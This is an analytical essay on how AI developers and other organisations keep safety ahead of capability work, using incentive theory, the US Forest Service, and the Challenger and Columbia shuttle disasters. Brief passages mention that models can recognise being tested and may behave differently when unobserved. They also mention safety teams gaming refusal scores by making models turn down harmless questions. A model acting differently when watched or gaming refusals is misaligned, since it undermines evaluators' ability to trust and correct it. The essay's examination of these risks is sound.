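# How organisations keep safety as a first priority when their main purpose is capability development

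## Purpose, priority and where a safety function can sit

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence systems and sell access to them. Among the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three say that the technology could do harm and that they intend to build it responsibly, but they would not exist if they did not build it.

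Nuclear utilities, space agencies, navies, airlines, oil drillers and banks all exist mainly to do something other than be safe. Over the decades they have tried various ways to keep schedule pressure from always overriding safety. Some gave the job to people inside the organisation, and in other cases governments set up separate institutions. The results of these efforts bear on a question AI developers now face, which is whether safety can stay first year after year in an organisation that exists mainly for something else, or whether it needs an institution of its own.

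### Purpose and priority

An organisation's *primary purpose* is the reason it exists. It is what funders pay for, what the organisation hires people to do and what outsiders judge it by. A *secondary purpose* is any other goal that the organisation holds or that the law requires it to serve. For an airline, carrying passengers is the primary purpose and avoiding crashes is a secondary one, however much everyone there cares about safety. For an AI developer, the candidate for primary purpose is *capability development*, which means work that makes AI systems able to do more, and the products that come out of it.

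A *priority* is a rule that decides which of two goals gives way when an organisation cannot meet both. A secondary purpose can have priority over the primary one. An airline that grounds its flights in an ice storm puts safety ahead of transport, although transport is still its main purpose.

Nobody can therefore observe a priority on an ordinary day. In good weather, an airline that would ground its flights in a storm looks the same as one that would not. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made this point about Anthropic's promises in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, saying that the "real test" comes if and when public benefit becomes costly.

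### Three readings of "safety first"

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or can break into a computer network unaided. Evaluations are fallible, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that this is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

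Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model, and a rival will launch a comparable one in two weeks. One evaluation in the developer's safety framework needs three weeks. The developer could launch up to two weeks before the rival if it skipped the evaluation, but finishing it would mean launching a week after. Even if every executive believes in "safety first", they can disagree about what to do, because the phrase has at least three meanings.

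If safety is an *absolute condition*, the company doesn't release the model until it meets the bar, regardless of the rival's date. If the model fails in week three, the company keeps waiting. This is the strictest reading, but how strict it is depends on the bar. Managers who may not skip a test can still shorten it to twelve days, or take the risk off the list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it meant that a model no longer had to clear that bar.

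If safety is a *heavy weight in a trade-off*, the executives do a sum, explicitly or otherwise. Let C be the commercial cost of waiting, H the harm that a serious flaw would do after release, p the chance that the test would catch such a flaw, and w the weight that the company puts on harm to others relative to its own money. The company waits when

w × p × H > C.

In an invented example, waiting to release a model costs $100 million, the harm would come to $2 billion, and waiting has a 1 in 100 chance of catching it. The expected harm prevented by waiting is therefore $20 million. A company that weighs harm and money equally (w = 1) releases the model. A company that gives harm ten times the weight (w = 10) counts the $20 million as $200 million, and waits. If the rival's model turns out to be very good and the cost of waiting rises to $300 million, the second company releases too, even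 though it cares about safety as much as before.

The cost of waiting does change in practice. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* anticipated a case much like this, in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first and analysts conclude that Anthropic is slow and too safe. C is also easier to estimate than p and H, because it comes from a sales forecast while they are closer to guesses. Economists call the wider difficulty the *multitask problem*, in which only one of two tasks is easy to measure and rewarding that one draws effort from the other.

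On the weakest reading, safety is a *tie-breaker* that decides only when the commercial case is about even. In the example, the commercial case clearly favours release, so the company ships the model untested. If the rival's launch had slipped to week five, the company would have lost little by waiting. It would then have finished the test and truthfully said that it had put safety first.

An outsider who sees the company give up a valuable lead for safety can rule out the reading that safety is only a tie-breaker. She still cannot tell whether safety is an absolute condition or a heavy weight, because the company would wait in either case. To find out, she would have to watch several conflicts in which waiting meant giving up more each time, and see whether the company ever went ahead. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to Los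 Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That looks like a real conflict in which the company put safety first, but it would fit either an absolute condition or a heavy weight.

### Why agreement between the goals proves little

Developers would do much of their safety work anyway, for commercial reasons. A language model fresh from its initial training continues whatever text a user gives it. Further training to follow instructions makes it safer, because it becomes less likely to do things that nobody asked for, and also turns it into something people will pay for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a company with no interest in safety would also invest in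 controllable models, so we can't tell from that investment whether a company cares about safety.

Safety and capability also overlap in how they are measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that around half of the benchmarks often measured capability as well. Scores for truthfulness and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what people intend) rose with capability. Calibration and bias had relatively low correlations with capability, and sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons had negative ones. A developer could therefore report steady progress on many safety measures simply by making its models more capable, but it would do poorly on the measures where safety and capability diverge.

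Nobody can cleanly divide all the work into safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition that could support limits on the computing power companies use for capabilities. They concluded that an exact classification was not feasible and chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capability work.

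So the informative cases are the ones where an organisation gives something up for safety. Amodei offered one in October 2026. He wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise looser filters to win customers from Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his message in full. The message is a company's account of its own sacrifices, but it does describe the kind of case that is informative.

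### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the annual return that American non-profits file with the tax authority, gives the organisation's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for the very broadly capable systems it hopes to build. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the older wording had been stronger: AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The current mission omits both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Fortune (2026) reported concern that the company, having restructured as a for-profit business, would now put less emphasis on safety.

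I would be careful with that inference if the only evidence were a tax form.

Altman signed the return, with the weaker wording, on 17 November 2025. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had strengthened one of its rules by signing an agreement with California's attorney general that gave the company's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt releases (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

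OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an absolute rule for conflicts. As quoted by index.vn, it said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Index.vn found no such commitment in the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026.

Under its charter, Anthropic must "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals under that charter, listing the technical problems of AI safety first and spreading prosperity fourth. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance shareholders' interests against this mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. This legal duty makes the mission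 closer to one consideration in a trade-off than to an absolute condition, and the law does not specify how much weight it must be given.

Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". As in Anthropic's charter, the verb describes making AI and an adverb expresses the concern for safety. People would probably describe a secondary purpose they take seriously in this way. None of the current mission statements settles what happens in week two of the release example.

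### Anthropic's argument, and the reply from its accounts

Anthropic's leaders would dispute that safety is secondary for them. The founders wrote in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that they were not confident it would go well. On this view, they build frontier models to influence how everybody builds them. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. He argues that a company can put far more effective pressure on others when it is at the frontier.

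Critics reply that an organisation's motives are separate from its incentives. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss what founders, funders and employees stand to gain, even though all of them face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Anthropic's accounts give this objection some support. Of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion on computing capacity to train and run models. "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the public prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but the draft that Reuters reviewed gave no figure for spending on safety.

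Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI systems did themselves. Both figures are probably low, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* relays the caveat that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. Even if the true share were three times as large, most of the research computing would still go to capability.

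By the definition above, capability development is Anthropic's primary purpose, because customers pay for it and the company would not exist without it. This is true even though the founders may sincerely have started the company for the sake of safety. But a company's accounts don't show which goal takes priority. A refinery's fire crew, for example, may have the power to shut the plant even though it takes a tiny share of the budget.

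If safety work is only effective at the frontier, as the frontier argument holds, then falling behind also harms safety, and the executives in the release example gain a safety reason to skip the test. Safety and capability development then seem not to conflict, which removes the evidence that would show which one the organisation puts first. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, replying to this and other complaints, conceded that it was among the things that could have been handled better.

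He also pointed to conflicts that Anthropic had resolved in favour of safety. He wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and that it probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were large, though he suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Anthropic therefore seems to give safety substantial weight, up to roughly the point where it would lose its place at the front.

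### Where a safety function can sit

However much weight an organisation gives to safety, someone has to argue for it when it conflicts with the organisation's main purpose. That person can work in one of four places, and the release example has a different outcome in each.

A *team within research* is closest to the work. Its members know the model best and can change how colleagues train it long before anyone discusses a launch date. In the example, they are probably running the three-week test. They can report that it is unfinished, but the decision belongs to a manager who is also responsible for the launch.

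An *internal office with stop authority* has the recognised power to halt or delay work without the consent of the people who want it to go ahead. Such an office could hold the model until week three. An internal review group does not necessarily have this power. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates its research and projects, and one of the council's two chairs is the chief operating officer, according to the company's *Responsibility & Safety*. An executive in that job is also responsible for the primary purpose.

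A *body above management* can overrule the chief executive, or replace the people who appoint one. Examples are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and can appoint a majority of the directors. These bodies depend on hearing about the unfinished test in time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's arrangements that explicitly gives the board the final say on such releases.

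Finally, safety can be the job of a *separate institution*, with its own employer and budget. A *dedicated public body* is one that the state sets up for the safety or security of a technology that others build, so safety is its primary purpose. Its staff lose nothing if the launch is delayed. But they know less about the model than the people who trained it, and they can only advise or object unless a law lets them hold the release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency from companies is no longer enough and asks governments to take on more of this work. Anthropic also plans to take in *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They would be there in week two, but their presence alone would not give them the power to stop the launch.

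## Why the goal that is harder to measure loses effort

Open conflicts like the one over the three-week test are occasional, but staff decide every day how to divide their time between making a model more capable and making it safer. Those choices determine how much safety work has been done by the time a conflict arises. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), shows what happens to such choices when an employer can measure one task but not the other.

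One example is the dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Both sides could be right, since a reward for one task can raise a worker's total effort while drawing effort away from others.

### The multitask model

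Suppose an AI developer employs an engineer who divides her effort between capability (t1) and safety (t2). The employer has a rough measure of t1, perhaps from benchmark scores, but no measure of t2. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured capability. In a real company, the bonus would include promotion, status and the rising value of her shares, as far as these depend on measured results.

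The engineer picks the two efforts that leave her best off. She adds capability work until one more unit would cost her as much effort as the bonus is worth. Safety work earns no bonus, so she does it only for as long as she enjoys it. The employer anticipates this and sets the bonus that maximises their joint gain, which is the value of the work, minus what the effort costs her, minus the compensation she needs for having an uncertain income. The best rate, if she does some of each task, is

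a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·v·(C11 − C12²/C22)).

- a is the bonus per unit of measured capability.
- B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of capability effort and of safety effort.
- C11 and C22 are the rates at which each kind of work gets more tiring as she does more of it.
- C12 is the amount by which an extra unit of one kind of work makes the next unit of the other more tiring.
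- r is the strength of her dislike of uncertain pay.
- v is the variance of the error in the capability measure, or how noisy it is.

The fraction C12/C22 is the amount of safety effort the engineer drops when she does one more unit of capability work. The numerator is therefore the value of that extra capability minus the value of the safety it displaces. The denominator is larger when the measure is noisier or the engineer is more averse to risk, so the bonus should be smaller in either case.

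Now suppose that effort costs her

½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − 4t2.

The first two terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more she does of it, and the third means that tiredness from one carries over to the other. The last term represents her liking for safety work. With no bonus, she puts 4 units of effort into safety and none into capability. At a = 4, she puts 2.67 into each. At a = 8, she puts 8 into capability and none into safety, although she likes safety work as much as before and nobody has told her to neglect it.

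If capability is worth 10 to the employer, safety is worth 6 and r·v is 1, the best bonus rate is (10 − 3)/1.75 = 4. Even with a perfect measure of capability (v = 0), the best rate would be only 7. An employer who cared only about capability would then pay the full 10, so the reduction of 3 is purely to protect safety work. If safety is worth 12 and r·v is again 1, the best rate falls to (10 − 6)/1.75 = 2.29.

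The last figure needs correcting because the formula compares bonuses only with one another, not with a flat salary. If value rises in proportion to effort, the joint gain is 54.1 with a bonus of 2.29 and 56 with a flat salary. The engineer does no capability work until the bonus passes 2, but she bears risk on the whole bonus, so a small bonus lowers the joint gain. When safety is worth only 6, the bonus of 4 is better than a flat salary, with a joint gain of 34.7 rather than 32.

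B2 is the value of safety to the employer, so it includes harm to strangers only as far as the employer takes that harm into account. A company that values safety at 6 when it is worth 12 to everyone affected will set a bonus of 4, even though flat pay would have been better for the world. It can make this mistake while managing its staff well by its own standards.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved the stronger result that if effort moves freely between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They used it to explain why homeowners rarely write penalties for lateness into renovation contracts. A builder racing to meet a deadline would skimp on attention to detail, which the homeowner can't easily specify. The explanation fits, though they acknowledged another one, which is that such contracts change so often that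 a deadline would soon be void.

The conflict eases when C12 is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. If the carry-over term in the example were −½t1t2, the best bonus would rise from 4 to 7.43. Training a model to follow instructions may be work of this kind, but three weeks of testing for dangerous capabilities mostly isn't. Customers' demand for safe models raises B2, which is a reason to reward capability less, but it doesn't remove the conflict because the engineer's hours are as scarce as before.

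### Giving the unmeasured task to someone else

An employer with two workers can also divide the tasks by how easy they are to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered two identical people and a large number of small tasks, and found that no task should be shared. One person should take all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a somewhat lighter load, while the other takes the easily measured ones, with strong rewards. The strong rewards then don't draw anyone away from the tasks that are hard to measure.

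At an AI developer, this would mean a safety team whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches or sales. A safety researcher who owns a lot of company stock is only partly separated in this sense, even if she never works on a product.

The result assumes that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. The worked example does not make this assumption. With safety worth 6, two engineers who each do both jobs at the best bonus produce a joint gain of 69.3, while two specialists produce 57, because mixed work is less tiring and the capability specialist gives up work she likes. Splitting the jobs can therefore reduce the joint gain, and is most justified where rewards for capability are high and hard to turn down.

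A more basic difficulty is that some tasks can't be split. Holmstrom and Milgrom conceded that a worker who produces output also determines its quality. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, went further, arguing that one action often serves several goals, some measurable and some not, so an employer can't sort actions by how measurable they are. Their example is a business-school teacher who encourages discussion, which helps students think through a problem but can also disrupt the flow of the class. Choosing training data for an AI model is similarly both capability work and safety work, because the data affects what the model can do and how it behaves.

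### Timber and owls

Biber, a law professor, applied the theory to American federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), treating Congress as the employer. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus, but it can raise or cut its budget and summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicted that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and get in the way of more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured the agency, because officials still need results they can show.

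His main case is the United States Forest Service. An 1897 law required the managers of the national forests to protect water and timber. Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife in 1960, and in 1976 it required the Service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. But timber production kept rising through the late 1970s and 1980s. The Service judged its field staff by timber quotas, and felled timber is much easier to count than wildlife. In the mid-1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking one major bird species in one forest could cost more than $1 million a year.

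In the 1970s biologists began to warn that logging in the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl, which depends on old forest. The Forest Service was slow to collect information about the owl. According to a participant in its decisions, officials then refused to change their timber plans because they lacked "adequate data". When nobody measures a goal, staff can neglect it and officials can then use the missing data as a reason to do nothing.

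The Bureau of Land Management, which runs other federal land, had similar trouble. Congress's audit office found in 1991 that both agencies spent very little on wildlife and usually failed to carry out the monitoring promised in their own plans.

Better measurement would have helped, and the agencies could in principle have developed it themselves, but Biber gives several reasons why they often don't. Some goals, such as scenic beauty, are too subjective to measure well. Public agencies also pay poorly, so they rely on a clear mission to attract staff, and that mission then shapes what staff think is worth measuring. In the 1950s, more than nine in ten of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters, whose profession judged itself by how well it managed timber.

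However, the case can't show how much of the neglect came from measurement, because the White House and the congressional committees that controlled the budget were also pressing for more timber, and part of the Service's money came from timber sales. Biber acknowledges this and calls the outcome "probably overdetermined". In the model's terms, timber was highly rewarded as well as easy to reward.

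The remedies he sets out differ mainly in who does the extra work:

- Congress can take a decision back. In the Wilderness Act of 1964 it reserved to itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. It has since had to pass dozens of statutes to manage them.
- It can divide an agency, as it did with nuclear power. This fails where the goals share the same ground. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing in one forest would need a coordinator, who would then face all the goals at once.
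- It can try to change the agency from within. A law that took effect in 1970 made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, and many had to hire biologists and other specialists to do it.
- It can bring in a second agency, either to comment on the first one's decisions or to block them. A power to block secures minimum standards more reliably than comment does, at the price of more litigation or more of the legislature's own time.

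### Attending to one goal at a time

The worker described so far can weigh every goal against every other. In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March instead describe organisations as containing groups that want different things and never fully settle their differences. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's summary of the book, organisations live with these conflicts by giving different decisions to different units, using spare resources to placate the groups that lose out, and attending to conflicting goals one at a time.

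Attending to goals one at a time is less reassuring when one of them is safety. Managers see sales figures every week and have to respond to them. They may have to respond to safety problems only after an accident or a near miss, and their attention can drift back to the launch schedule once the alarm has passed. There is less research on this than one might expect. Keil et al. (2023), in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, note that researchers since Cyert and March have mostly assumed that managers pick one goal, usually a financial one, and stick to it.

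Ethiraj and Levinthal used a computer simulation to study how pursuing several goals at once affects an organisation. Everyone in the simulated organisation wants the same things, so nobody shirks or pursues a private agenda. But the managers can't convert the goals into a single score, so they can't accept a loss on one goal for a larger gain on another. In the first version, each person works independently and has several weakly related goals. In later versions, people's decisions affect one another.

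When an organisation pursues many goals at once, it stops changing because its members can't find changes that improve performance on all of them. As a rough illustration, if any change has an even chance of helping or hurting each goal, independently of the others, one change in four will help both of two goals, but only about one in a thousand will help all of ten. The problem gets worse as members' decisions become more interdependent.

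Three simplifications let the simulated organisation make progress again. Managers could pursue a single goal throughout, give each department different goals, or have the whole organisation pursue one goal for a while and then switch to another. Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that managers who can't weigh every goal at once do better with a deliberately incomplete set, and that this also improves performance on the goals left out.

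For an AI developer, the second of these supports having a safety department with its own goals. The other two look much riskier. If the single goal is capability, any benefit to safety is a side effect. Switching between goals works if the organisation can make up later for what it neglected earlier, which it often can with sales or costs, but not with the safety of a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work) and strangers have copied them. The simulation contains no data from real organisations, so it supports a mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect is.

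### Which safety work can be measured

An AI developer can track its capability work with many numbers, including benchmark scores, revenue, users and launch dates. It can also track some of its safety work, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, how often testers get past its filters, how many reported flaws engineers have fixed, and whether an evaluation finished before launch.

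A safety scorecard can't count the harms that didn't happen or the dangers that nobody thought to test for. It can't show that a model behaves the same way when it has no sign of being tested. It also won't record the work of an engineer who talked her colleagues out of a risky design in its first week, although she may have done more for safety than the whole testing programme.

Accidents can be counted, but severe ones are too rare to help much in judging a safety team. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and an excellent safety team halves it. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster rises from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. Most companies would therefore have a clean record with or without the excellent team.

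Rewarding the safety work that produces numbers helps that work compete with capability, but it also recreates the multitask problem inside the safety team, where effort moves from unmeasured safety to measured safety. A team judged by refusals can improve its score by making the model turn down harmless questions, or by training it on the requests in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to raise her own rating. An easier way for developers to improve their scores on the benchmarks that *Safetywashing* criticised is to make the model more capable.

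A rule can sometimes protect hard-to-measure work when a reward can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should rely more on restrictions where performance is hard to measure, and that this partly explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. A ban on launching before an evaluation is complete removes the gain from skipping it, without anyone having to put a value on the evaluation. But it doesn't stop staff from finishing the evaluation on time and doing it badly.

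### Pride and committed staff

Many people work on safety because they think it matters, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because the model already allows for such motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy work up to a point, which is why people on flat pay do any work at all.

In the worked example, the engineer's liking for safety work is the 4 in the last term. If it were 6, she would do 2.67 units of safety work at a capability bonus of 8, instead of none, and would stop only when the bonus reached 12. Her commitment therefore affects how much safety work she does, but while she does some of each task, every extra unit of bonus removes two-thirds of a unit of safety effort, however strong that commitment is. A company that relies on its staff's principles while steadily raising the rewards for capability will get less and less safety work, and it may not notice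 until there is none left.

Professional pride may be stronger in practice than in the model. Some people will not skip a safety check for any amount of money, so a smooth trade-off between effort and money describes them poorly. Where a company can find such people, selecting them will help more than the model predicts.

Staff selection can work for either goal, however. The Forest Service chose people who believed in its mission, trained them hard and promoted from within, which produced a loyal staff devoted to timber. Its outlook had shifted by the 1990s, partly because it had recruited people from a wider range of backgrounds. Surveys found that the more diverse staff leaned further towards environmental protection. Biber cautions that environmental specialists can end up in units with little influence over planning, where they make small improvements to projects others have already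 chosen.

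## How small decisions wear down a safety priority

A safety priority can also weaken without anyone being rewarded for neglecting it. In *drift*, an organisation moves gradually towards danger through decisions that each look reasonable at the time. The managers involved may still believe that safety comes first.

### Three boundaries

The engineer Jens Rasmussen studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation costs too much to run and fails. Beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept. The third is the limit of safe performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

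Inside the boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give this movement a direction. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do things, which moves it away from overwork. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary, which is also the hardest to see, because a budget overrun appears in the monthly accounts while an unsafe practice may show no effect for years.

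Most hazardous industries use several layers of safeguards so that one failure does no harm. Rasmussen argued that the layers also hide their own decay, because when one safeguard lapses and the others hold, no accident follows and nobody learns of the lapse.

Suppose that an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. The chance of an accident is then one in a million. Now three departments each save money in a way that makes their own safeguard fail 1 time in 10. Each department assumes that the other two safeguards are intact and makes a defensible calculation that the risk has risen only to one in 100,000. Because all three safeguards are weaker, the real risk is one in 1,000, a thousand times what it was.

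Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate choices about loading, passenger numbers, timetables and crew working patterns, mostly to save time or money. None of them could see how those choices combined. He thought that without the particular mistake that sank the ship, another would probably have set off the accident later.

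He cited court reports on Zeebrugge, on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, and on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. These cases all ended badly, and without a comparison with organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, they show that drift can end in disaster but not how often. The model also has no units, so an investigator can usually locate the safety boundary only after someone has crossed it.

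### Why success makes a margin look wasteful

When an inspection finds a cracked part, managers can point to an accident that the repair may have prevented. After several years in which inspections find nothing, managers know exactly what the inspections cost but have very little evidence of their benefit.

In the release example, each clean test gives the executives a reason to lower their estimate of the chance that testing will catch a serious flaw, while the disadvantages of waiting stay the same. Eventually a shorter test seems to them the better choice, even if they care about harm as much as they did at the start.

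A clean safety record is some reason to lower the estimate of risk, but it is weak evidence when accidents are rare. It also reflects the risk with the safeguard in place, while someone who wants to remove the safeguard needs to know the risk without it.

Rasmussen doubted two of the usual remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin by using it up, and a campaign counters the pressures only while someone keeps it going. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it.

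### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, traced the physical cause to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal called an O-ring.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the commission that investigated the earlier Challenger disaster found that neither NASA nor Morton-Thiokol, which made the boosters, had adequately tested the booster joint or found a solution to its recurring problems. Managers at both organisations came to treat a violation of a design requirement as an acceptable flight risk.

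The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the design predicts, and she did not think the managers knowingly broke rules to meet a schedule. When engineers found damage to a seal, they investigated it, found an explanation and concluded that enough margin remained to fly. The shuttle then flew and came back. Similar damage no longer surprised them, because they had already analysed and accepted it. Accepting worse damage then took only a small step beyond what they had accepted before.

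On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the unusual cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA had required "a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch". The engineers could not prove it, partly because the earlier flights had survived. When objectors have to prove that going ahead is unsafe, uncertainty about the risk favours going ahead.

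The Commission also stressed failures of communication. It described NASA's safety system as "silent" and thought that the people who decided to launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. If so, better reporting would have fixed the problem. But if the organisation had already learned to regard the damage as normal, as in Vaughan's account, senior managers could have received every report and still approved the launch.

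### The pattern returns

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely, much as shuttles had returned with damaged seals before the *Challenger* accident. In the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, Gehman, Barry and colleagues judged the management of the shuttle programme to be "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

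After *Challenger*, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and moved control of the programme to its headquarters. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but didn't give it the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended. The space centres kept their own safety staff, who reported to the centres' directors.

In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA announced that it would cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes the decision to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission by adding layers of inspection that made the safety programme bloated and costly. No shuttle had been lost since flights resumed, so the inspections looked like an unnecessary expense.

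The first cuts seemed to do little harm. NASA reduced the shuttle's operating costs by 21 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and an outside review found that the savings came mainly from greater efficiency. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the International Space Station had to come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA's internal review then concluded that NASA could cut another 5,900 shuttle jobs without compromising safety.

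In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the space shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organisation, "without reducing safety". NASA's independent safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA took the committee's advice and handed much of the shuttle's operation to a private contractor. The contractor had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it could also keep 35 per cent of any savings.

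NASA moved control of the programme back from headquarters to the Johnson Space Center in 1996. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure from before *Challenger*. He said NASA had used the newer structure for ten years "without a mishap", and he saw no reason to change it. He lost the argument and resigned. O'Connor took the clean record as evidence that the safeguard worked, but others had taken it as evidence that NASA could afford to economise, and the record was consistent with both views.

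By 2002 the changes had added up:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle workforce, including contractors | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) |
| NASA's own shuttle staff | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) |
| Purchasing power of the shuttle budget | full level | about 40 per cent lower after a decade |

Over the same decade, NASA's overall budget lost only 13 per cent of its purchasing power. The agency was planning as if the shuttle could fly on or near any scheduled date, although technical problems had grounded the fleet for a month or more three times. Building the space station depended on those dates. The board found "intense schedule pressure" to deliver one station component by a date the board considered artificial.

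These figures don't prove that the cuts raised the risk. In 1989, before most of them, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. At 98 per cent, the expected number of losses in 113 flights is a little over two, and two shuttles were lost in the 113 flights up to and including *Columbia*'s last. *Columbia* could therefore have been lost to a risk that was there from the start. The 87 successful flights between the disasters are also weak evidence that the risk rose later, because a shuttle that was 98 per cent reliable would have had about a one-in-six chance of completing them all.

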